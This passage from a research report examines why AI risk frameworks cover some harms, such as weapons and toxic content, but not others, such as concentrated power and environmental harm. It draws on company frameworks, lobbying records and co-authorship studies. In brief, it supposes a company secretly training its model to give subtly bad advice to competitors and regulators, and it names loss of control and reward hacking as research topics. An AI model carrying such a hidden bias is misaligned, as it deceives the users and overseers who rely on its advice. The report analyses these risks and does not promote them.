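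### Why concentrated power has no comparable score

Saeri and colleagues define this harm as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or can use powerful systems. Several measures are relevant to this harm, but none measures an AI model. Competition regulators, for example, often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Three companies with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800, while ten companies with equal shares give 10 × 10² = 1,000.

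Tests of a model would give the same results whether one company controlled it or ten competing companies each ran an identical copy, although power would be far more concentrated in the first case. Market figures are available only after release, and they don't measure political power. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an audit of what developers and outside researchers report, excluded "authority concentration" because it depends on how people deploy a system.

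Testers can score interacting AI agents, but the score applies to the whole group. A tester could put several agents in a simulated market and count how often they fix prices, but the result would depend on which agents took part. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before the tester varies the task, and some of the models may belong to competitors. Yu and colleagues note that some effects, such as agents copying one another's choices, appear only when agents interact, so testing each one alone would miss them.

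Tests for these risks exist, however. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey published in May, rates benchmark coverage of multi-agent risks as "High" and coverage of direct misuse as only "Moderate". The survey covers newer tests designed for agents, which probably explains the contrast with the zeros in *Bench-2-CoP*. Federal documents hardly mention multi-agent risks, but the count stops in January 2026, so their writers may not have had time to respond to the new tests. If later federal documents still hardly mention these risks, a lack of tests will be a poor explanation for the omission.

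Some harms build up over one person's many conversations with an AI. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) gives the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply could pass a standard safety test while the student becomes emotionally dependent. A study lasting several months might detect this, but by then the company may have replaced the model.

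### Tests that followed concern

Concern about biological weapons came before much of the measurement, whereas the hypothesis assumes that a test comes first and attention follows. Researchers were warning by 2023 that chatbots might help novices learn dangerous laboratory skills. Models later outperformed experts on written biology tests, but those tests could not show whether a beginner would succeed in a laboratory.

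In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked on five tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards turned off.

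Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. The result applies only to models from mid-2025.

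The 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Funders would be unlikely to pay for such a trial unless they already considered the danger serious. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the EU's Code had both listed biological weapons before the results came out. But both could draw on written tests, so measurement and concern probably reinforced each other.

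Something similar happened with the Code as a whole. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026) presents 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. Its developers started with the Code's four mandatory risks and looked for benchmarks that fit them. Many of the benchmarks may be older than the Code, but the Code's list of risks determined how the developers selected and grouped them.

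Bias is a less certain example. Hagendorff's table shows that reports by the White House and the research institute AI Now discussed fairness in 2016, two years before the bias tests Winogender and WinoBias. But researchers could already measure bias in simpler systems, so the dates do not show whether attention or measurement came first.

If attention to a harm can bring funding to measure it, the lack of a score for concentrated power may partly result from neglect. Rauh and colleagues point out that social scientists already have suitable methods for studying effects across society, such as long-term studies and economic indicators. A correlation between tests and coverage in risk frameworks would not show which caused the other. A better study would record when the first usable test and the first detailed rule appeared for each harm.

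### Environmental harm as a test case

Data centers meter their electricity, and the International Energy Agency estimates and forecasts their total use. Yet the federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied rarely mention environmental harm and almost never cover it in detail.

A defender of the hypothesis could object that these totals describe whole data centers, while the hypothesis is about single models. But a developer can also estimate the energy that it used to train a model before releasing it:

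energy = number of chips × average power per chip × hours

For example, training a model on 10,000 chips that each draw 0.7 kilowatts for 2,000 hours uses 14 million kilowatt-hours. That causes 5,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions if the local grid emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and 700 tonnes if it emits 0.05 kilograms. These figures leave out cooling, chip manufacturing, and all use of the model after release. Emissions therefore depend heavily on the data center's location, and one developer told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers won't reveal the zip code. This makes an exact figure difficult to calculate, but a developer could still publish the energy use and a range for the emissions.

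Developers used to report more of this information. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers published when they released models, from 0 (no information on a subject) to 3 (a detailed evaluation). The average score for environmental impact fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. The two groups come from different mixes of companies, but reporting also declined within individual companies.

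Energy did not become harder to measure in those three years, so measurability can't explain the decline. One developer pointed to incentives, saying that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad. Reuel and colleagues do blame a lack of reliable methods for thin reporting on privacy and on the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, so the hypothesis may hold for those subjects. Only 8 percent of developers' reports covered those working conditions.

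### Whether a harm needs a test to get detailed coverage

A harm can get detailed coverage without a test for it, and having a test does not guarantee such coverage. Nobody can score a race between countries by testing a model, yet 41 federal documents cover such races well, more than cover discrimination well. A law can require reports, audits or new committees without setting a numerical limit.

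More testing of a problem does not reliably lead to more detailed coverage either. Unreliable performance is among the most heavily tested problems in *Bench-2-CoP*, but only 27 percent of the federal documents that mention it cover it well. The figure is 44 percent for lack of transparency, which is much harder to measure with a single number.

Toxic content fits the hypothesis best. The federal documents cover it in the most depth, and Reuel and colleagues found that developers and outside researchers reported most consistently on sensitive content, a similar category. One developer they interviewed said that sensitive content was easier to define and measure than other social impacts. Another interviewee said the reason was that companies worry about their reputations. Both could be true, since testers can easily count offensive replies and journalists can easily quote them.

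Company frameworks are less likely to include harms that no test measures. Concentration of power would fail OpenAI's measurability requirement today. The companies best able to pay for better measurements may have little reason to do so.

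## Evidence on institutional incentives from company frameworks and lobbying

The developer who called the environment "a touchy subject" gave a reason for silence unrelated to measurement. The incentives hypothesis holds, more generally, that organizations list harms they can manage at an acceptable cost and leave out harms whose remedies would threaten their own position.

Biological weapons are a convenient harm for an AI company to list because the wrongdoer is someone outside the company, and the company can respond with filters and monitoring while it continues to sell the model. Concentrated power is much less convenient to list, since the remedy might be to break up the company or make it share its technology. This can matter even if nobody acts in bad faith, because a safety team may have no authority to write about its employer's market share.

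Companies may also have a legal reason to keep their lists of harms short. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that adds a harm to its framework therefore makes promises that someone might enforce. It can avoid that risk by leaving out harms the law does not require it to cover.

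### What the company policies cover

Companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks in September 2023. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies had agreed to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published theirs by December 2025, when METR, the research organization that first proposed such policies, updated its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table shows how many policies cover each danger, according to METR's short summaries.

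| Danger | Policies, of 12 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or similar weapons | 11 | All but Cohere |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 | All but Naver |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control, misalignment or advanced autonomy | 5 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
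| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Concentration of power, job losses, environmental harm | 0 | None |

(Naver's summary gives weapons only as an example of misuse, so its policy may cover cyberattacks too.)

Experts rated concentrated power about as severe as cyberattacks and weapons, yet no company includes it. This looks damning, but a short list leaves out most things. The median framework in the AI Risk Repository covers 8 subdomains, and 41 percent of the Repository's frameworks include concentration of power. A typical company policy covers about three dangers. If companies chose harms in the same proportions as the Repository's authors, each policy would have about a 15 percent chance of including concentrated power (0.41 × 3/8). The chance that all 12 would omit it is then

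0.85¹² = 0.14, or 14 percent.

This calculation treats the policies as independent, but they aren't. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on Meta's policy for its own five criteria for tracking a capability. Copying makes a shared omission even more likely, so the absence of one harm from all 12 policies is weak evidence of self-interest. But companies clearly don't choose harms in the same proportions as academics. Under the same assumptions, weapons and cyberattacks would appear in only about three of the 12 policies.

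Cohere's list is the most unusual, covering malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere explicitly rejects risks from autonomous AI because it considers the research on them immature. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which might be sued over a discriminatory decision or hacked through insecure code. Its list may therefore reflect its customers' worries, which would mean that incentives can also bring ordinary harms into a policy.

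### How companies justify their choices

Stelling and colleagues scored the same 12 companies' policies from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of the assessment's four parts, risk identification, covers whether a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.

OpenAI scored highest on this part with 32 percent, followed by Anthropic (26), Meta (23), and Google DeepMind and xAI (22 each). Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each scored 7 percent, and the median was 16 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 47 percent.

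Companies give little explanation for why they leave some harms out of their frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10 percent for giving reasons for their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explains why the categories it excludes don't meet those criteria. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company considered and rejected a harm or nobody raised it.

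Companies also do not commit to looking for dangers they haven't already listed. All 12 scored 10 percent or less for testing meant to uncover new kinds of risk. Meta did better on a related criterion because it allows for adding "entirely new risk domains" once a model is in use.

These scores can't show whether companies avoid awkward subjects. The assessment expects a policy to cover four areas: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and loss of control, including automated AI research. A company could therefore get full marks for coverage without mentioning jobs or market power. Stelling and colleagues also scored written commitments rather than what companies do. They disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write G42's policy, which came third overall.

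One of their footnotes describes a more revealing case at xAI. A draft of the company's policy included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final policy without them. The hypothesis would predict this if the thresholds had become burdensome to keep. But xAI may have had another reason, such as doubts about the tests. The final policy also still covered cyberattacks, though less specifically.

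### Manipulation at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Manipulation is a useful case because two companies with similar products changed their policies in opposite directions within about five months.

OpenAI's first framework, a test version from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy (a model's ability to act on its own). The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of them "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited its work on technical standards for showing where digital content comes from, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

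OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed other ways the company would deal with persuasion: its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

OpenAI did not specify which of its five criteria persuasion fails. Its wording suggests the severity criterion, but persuasion might also fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since people can answer propaganda over time. OpenAI had published persuasion ratings for models such as GPT-4o under the first framework, so a complete lack of tests can't be the reason.

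The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even put persuasion among its research categories, where it placed nuclear capabilities. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

That September, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added "harmful manipulation" as a risk category. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", causing harm on a severe scale. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that the addition built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative told the news site Axios about new tests with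 human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Google DeepMind (2026) later published a method for testing whether AI manipulates people. Researchers record each participant's attitude to a subject, then randomly assign the person to a group without AI, a group that an AI system explicitly tries to steer, or a group in which the steering is not explicit. They then measure the person's attitude again and look for changes in behavior. The method measures both how often a model manipulates people and how well the manipulation works.

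The two companies share some views about the harm, although only Google DeepMind listed it. Google DeepMind expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks that society can defend itself. OpenAI likewise emphasizes solutions outside the company. But OpenAI used this reasoning to explain why persuasion belonged outside its list, while Google DeepMind used it to argue against expensive security measures. Companies evidently have considerable discretion even when they reason alike, so both incentives and honest disagreement could influence their decisions.

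Self-interest alone would not have predicted that Google would be the company to add manipulation. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it has at least as much reason as OpenAI to avoid the subject of influencing people. Law may explain the addition better. The final EU Code of Practice made manipulation a mandatory risk in July 2025, and Google announced that month that it would sign the Code. Flynn and colleagues do not mention the Code among their reasons for the addition, so the timing is only suggestive.

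### How the two companies treat manipulation now

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still includes manipulation and still calls its approach exploratory. It recommends somewhat stronger security for all the misuse dangers it lists, including measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. To cover significant but less extreme harm, this version introduced lower warning levels for weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

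OpenAI's main policy still omits persuasion. The company was applying that policy in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A rewrite of the policy began that month and may change which risks it covers.

However, manipulation has returned in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet EU and California law. The framework lists manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It defines three tiers of danger for each of the other harms but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks it can handle manipulation better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand.

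*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces a passage of the EU Code that calls for companies to set measurable tiers for every systemic risk they identify. OpenAI's public document sets none for manipulation, but it is only a summary, and the full version for regulators may contain more. The law seems to have brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents, but without the detail the company gives to weapons.

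Anthropic has also written a separate document for legal compliance, while Google DeepMind has not, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI. A separate document lets a company cover a harm where the law requires it without changing its own policy. OpenAI, however, says it keeps both because its own policy may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond legal requirements.

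The incentives hypothesis does better at explaining which kind of manipulation the companies describe. Google DeepMind defines the danger as misuse, and OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. In these cases the manipulator is outside the company. Neither company gives the example of a chatbot that flatters or pressures people to keep them using it, although OpenAI's phrase "strategic distortion of human behavior" is broad enough to include that. OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being, but outside its framework for severe harms.

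### Differences between companies, governments and NGOs

If incentives determine coverage, different kinds of organizations should cover different topics. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, which examined 112 documents published by companies, governments and nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) from 25 countries between 2016 and mid-2019. The researchers coded how many of 25 ethical topics each document covered, and how deeply.

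In the documents Schiff and colleagues studied, governments and NGOs covered more topics than companies did, paid more attention to law and regulation, and involved more people in the drafting. A company has a reason not to recommend laws that would bind it, but a government is also more likely to write about law because making law is its job, so the difference need not come from self-interest. Schiff and colleagues suggest that it may involve both beliefs about an organization's responsibilities and tension between social and economic goals. The documents predate the first frontier safety framework.

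The April 2026 scoring of 21 laws, declarations and company policies by one person includes such frameworks. The scorer rated each document from 0 to 3 on eight domains of risk. Of all the pairings of a document and a domain, 58 percent had no coverage, and only 2 percent had specific provisions with enforcement. The table compares the scores of two companies' policies with the average score in some of these domains.

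| Domain | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | All 21 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.04 |
| Security and conflict | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.73 |
| Governance and institutions | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| People and society | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Economy | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.30 |

The scorer concludes that company policies are strong on risks the companies have a commercial interest in reducing, because safe products let them keep growing. On this view, the policies ignore market concentration, job losses and the capture of institutions because the companies are part of those problems.

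The figures support only part of this conclusion. Anthropic's score on the economy matches the average for all 21 documents, and both companies are close to average on people and society. They stand out for how much they write about technical dangers. They even score above average on governance, the domain that includes concentration among AI companies. But that domain also covers several other subjects, so the scores do not measure how either policy treats concentration itself.

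US federal documents also complicate the claim that companies' self-interest keeps concentration of power out of risk frameworks. These documents hardly mention the subject, although federal agencies would not lose market share by raising it. Either companies influence what governments write, or something other than companies' self-interest explains the omission.

### Lobbying and other influence on public rules

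For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation toward its own interests and away from the public's. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 mentioned the capture of academic research, and 9 mentioned the management of information.

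The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. The last most resembles uneven coverage of harms. The interviews show which channels well-placed people consider important, but not how much any law changed, and a small group working on the same policies may share the same impressions.

In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), Billy Perrigo of TIME reported on OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act, using documents that the magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. In 2022, OpenAI argued to EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, an early language model, should not automatically count as high-risk. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat all such systems as high-risk, although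 it gave their developers some separate duties.

The outcome matched OpenAI's request, but that does not prove OpenAI caused it. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, and legislators could have reached the same view independently. The dispute was also about who would have the duties, not which harms the law would name. Such lobbying could make fewer companies responsible for preventing harms without changing which harms are listed, and counting mentions of harms would not detect it.

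The EU Code of Practice would allow a closer study because its drafts changed so much. A researcher could collect the comments on each draft and record who asked to remove discrimination from the main list, who objected, and whose requests the drafters accepted. If the drafters accepted companies' requests more often than equally well-argued requests from campaigners, that would be good evidence of company influence. The record would still leave out informal meetings.

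### Whether scope explains the omissions

Companies can reasonably answer this hypothesis by saying that they wrote these policies for dangers a developer can detect in its own model. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework as covering severe risks from powerful capabilities "at the model level". No test of a single model can reveal how a labor market will change. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also state that they address other harms in separate policies.

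The EU Code gives this reply some support. Independent experts wrote the Code for a similar purpose, and its four mandatory risks largely match Google DeepMind's list. It includes concentration of power only as an example for companies to consider. The experts would not have lost money by making that risk mandatory, yet they reached much the same result as a company. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because the experts favored risks that were already on other lists and may have reproduced companies' earlier choices.

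Meta's policy also supports the scope explanation. For years Meta released its models' weights for anyone to use, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open release would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Listing concentrated power as a danger that its rivals were creating would therefore have suited Meta's business. But its policy covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which critics often raise as objections to open release.

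A sharper comparison would involve dangers that are equally easy to detect in a model but differ in how awkward they are for its developer. For example, a company could secretly train its model to favor the company's interests by giving subtly bad advice to competitors and regulators. Testers could look for this in the model itself, and the harm could be severe if the model were widely used, so a framework's scope would not justify leaving it out.

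METR's summaries of the 12 policies do not mention this danger. Google DeepMind considers a related risk, misuse by insiders, but judges that controls such as background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. Those controls might stop a rogue employee but would do little if the company's leaders ordered the misuse. This is only modest evidence of self-interest, because the danger is hypothetical and companies may not yet have good tests for it.

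Another comparison is between a company's risk framework and its other documents. If the company left a harm out of the framework because of scope, it should address that harm elsewhere, with specific measures and people responsible for them. Persuasion partly passes this test, since OpenAI named rules and investigations that would cover it. Environmental harm does much worse. Developers' reports on new models are a natural place for energy figures, but most of those figures disappeared even though the reports' purpose did not change. That decline is better evidence that incentives matter than any omission from a frontier safety framework.

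Companies openly consider cost when deciding how to handle the dangers their frameworks cover. Google DeepMind cited "the resulting costs to innovation" as one reason against higher security for models that could assist cyberattacks. It still recommended much stronger security for models that could fully automate AI research, even though it expected that to be expensive.

OpenAI may also reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. There is therefore more direct evidence that cost affects the strength of a company's measures than that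 cost decides which harms the company lists.

### Incentives of agencies, NGOs and funders

Government agencies, like companies, have something to lose, because they depend on elected officials for their budgets and powers. The White House has told NIST to remove climate change and misinformation from its framework, and NIST has little freedom to keep them, whatever its specialists think of the risks. An agency also has reason to concentrate on harms within its legal mandate, as the EPA did.

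NGOs need donors and a reputation for expertise, so they rarely gain by saying that their subject matters less than another. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on digital rights, defended the place of discrimination in the EU Code. SaferAI, which works on severe risks from advanced AI, judged coverage by a standard that omits discrimination. METR compares policies of a kind it invented. These incentives don't make the NGOs' arguments wrong, but an NGO's list of harms needs the same scrutiny as a company's. The breadth that Schiff and colleagues found across NGO documents may exist partly because different groups promote different harms.

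Funders can influence which harms get studied without interfering in any result. An association of AI companies helped pay for the trial of AI assistance in biology, and a bank paid for the expert survey on severity. No one has shown that either funder chose the research question, but a harm that no funder cares about may never get a trial or a survey. Research funding can also affect which subjects academics choose.

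The best test for all these organizations would be a case where incentives change but the harm stays the same, such as NIST's revision. If other agencies and the companies that use NIST's framework also stop mentioning climate change and misinformation, political pressure will be a likely cause. If only NIST's document changes, the pressure will have had a much narrower effect.

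## Evidence on author communities from citation and co-authorship studies

According to the author-community hypothesis, people who write a risk framework list the harms that researchers around them study, and later writers copy much of that list when they cite the framework. A severe harm could be left out because few people in the writers' circle work on it, even if nobody gains from the omission. If the framework is widely cited, later frameworks could then omit the same harm.

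The hypothesis makes two predictions that the incentives hypothesis does not. Frameworks from different research communities should list different harms even when their writers have the same employer. A framework should also resemble the frameworks it cites more than it resembles others on the same subject.

### Ethics researchers and safety researchers

People most often contrast two communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics grew largely out of studies of systems already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives examples such as research on face-analysis software that made more errors for some groups than others, and on a health care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. One of the field's main venues is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Typical subjects are discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can challenge.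 Ethics researchers usually trace these harms to the way people build and use a system in an unequal society, so they often propose regulating AI and giving the people affected a say.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine much more intelligent than people might escape their control. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, strongly influenced the field. Safety researchers publish at general machine learning conferences and on online forums, and they typically study deception by AI systems, loss of control and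 misuse for weapons.

Ethics researchers often object that a focus on improbable catastrophes takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Some safety researchers reply that extinction would make every other problem irrelevant. Engineers also complain that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into changes to a model.

### How separate the two communities are

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model remove irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score was

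safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords),

so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. They labeled papers that scored 1 as pure safety (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 as mixed. They gave authors the same labels by combining the scores of their papers.

In the network of authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field, safety or ethics. The safety group had 1,233 people and the ethics group 1,003. If they had chosen partners without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have been within the same field (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.51).

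But another 2,328 authors, just over half of the network, were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' were within their own field. Those two figures give exactly 83.1 percent overall if both people in every collaboration belong to either the safety or the ethics group. The calculation therefore seems to either exclude collaborations with mixed authors or assign those authors to one side. A single keyword from the other field is enough to make an author mixed, so many of these people may not work in both fields. Still, the communities are probably less divided than the 83.1 percent suggests.

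Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors appeared on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration comes from a few researchers writing with many others, whatever their field. The distance between the groups is better evidence of separation. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

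### What each community publishes

Communities that rarely write together could still study the same harms, so the content of their papers matters too. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and identified 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers (1,213). Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

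If frameworks simply list what researchers study, harms with many papers should appear in many frameworks. The table compares some of Silva's counts with the share of frameworks in the AI Risk Repository that mention the closest harm.

| Main subject of the paper | Papers | Share of the field's papers | Frameworks with the closest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 42% of ethics | 63% |
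| Privacy | 949 | 22% of ethics | 56% |
| Environmental and societal impact | 33 | 0.8% of ethics | 38% |
| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% of safety | 60% (all weapons and cyberattacks) |
| AI welfare | 1 | under 0.1% of safety | 3% |

Discrimination, privacy and AI welfare fit the hypothesis, but environmental harm and biological weapons do not. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Research on biological risk may appear in company reports or biology journals instead, or stay private because it is dangerous. Framework writers evidently list harms that their colleagues worry about, even if few of those colleagues publish on them at these conferences.

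Silva focuses mainly on racial harm. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of 254 papers focused on race in either field, only three described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Drawing on Black studies, Silva argues that whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The counts fit this argument, but they also fit a division of labor in which safety researchers leave racial bias to a field with more experience of it. Part of the split also comes from Silva's definitions, which count work on bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a problem of advanced AI safety. The finding about vocabulary does not depend on those definitions. A division of labor would still be a problem if everyone drafting a risk framework came from the same field.

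### A broader picture of safety research

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, dispute the idea that safety research is mainly about existential risk. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and ended up with 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make a system fail. The smallest, on undesirable behavior, included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Other groups covered privacy, attacks on AI systems, and systems too opaque to monitor.

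Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a common word in engineering, and many people who make image classifiers robust to noise may not think of themselves as part of an AI safety community. They acknowledge that the search also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Silva instead put general work on reliability in a separate category, so the two studies disagree largely about whom to count.

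Even under the broader definition, safety research leaves out some of what ethics researchers study. Most of the eight types concern ways a system can malfunction or be attacked, and none is about jobs, concentrated power or the environment. A framework written by this wider community might give more space to unreliable performance but could still leave out most social and economic harms.

### Company and university researchers

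Researchers may divide by employer as much as by field. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 of these as papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

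The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic. This fits both the incentives hypothesis and the author-community hypothesis, because a company may not want to publicize its products' biases, and people who study bias may prefer to work elsewhere.

Company and university papers differed much less on harms that appear after release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and copyright, and found them in 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. If the percentages refer to the safety and reliability papers, they represent about 15 and 48 papers, and the two-point gap could be due to chance. Universities have no AI products to protect, so commercial incentives can't fully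 explain their low figure. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers have little access to data on how people use deployed systems.

Company research also has more influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. If writers of new frameworks start from the best-known earlier ones, they will often start from a company's framework.

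### Inheritance in the MIT taxonomy

The MIT taxonomy started from a company's framework, the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, partly because researchers cited it so often. An earlier version from 2021 had 1,106 citations on Google Scholar by November 2025, more than any other framework Slattery and colleagues looked up there.

The starting taxonomy had 20 risks in six areas. These areas became the first six of the MIT taxonomy's seven domains, some under new names.

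| Area in the 2022 taxonomy | Subdomains that descend from it | Subdomains added to that domain |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination; toxic content; worse performance for some groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking or inferring sensitive information | Security flaws and attacks |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information | Loss of a shared picture of reality |
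| Malicious uses | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks (widened to include weapons); fraud | None |
| Human–computer interaction harms | Overreliance and unsafe use | Loss of human agency |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Environmental harm; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human work; unequal access to benefits (now part of concentration of power) | Races between developers; governance failure |
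| No equivalent | None | All six on failures and limits of AI systems |

Thirteen of the 24 subdomains therefore derive from the 2022 taxonomy, and the other 11 were added. On average, an inherited subdomain appears in 42 percent of frameworks, compared with about 28 percent for an added one. Removing Weidinger and colleagues' three taxonomies from the collection narrows the gap only from 14 percentage points to about 11.

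Other writers may have copied the DeepMind list, or the list may have drawn on the harms that people already discussed most. Older frameworks could help show which explanation is right, but only five of the 74 date from 2020 or earlier. Three of those five list AI systems with conflicting goals, one lists discrimination, and none lists toxic content or false information. This slightly favors copying, but we would also expect this pattern if chatbots made toxic and false text a more pressing problem after 2020.

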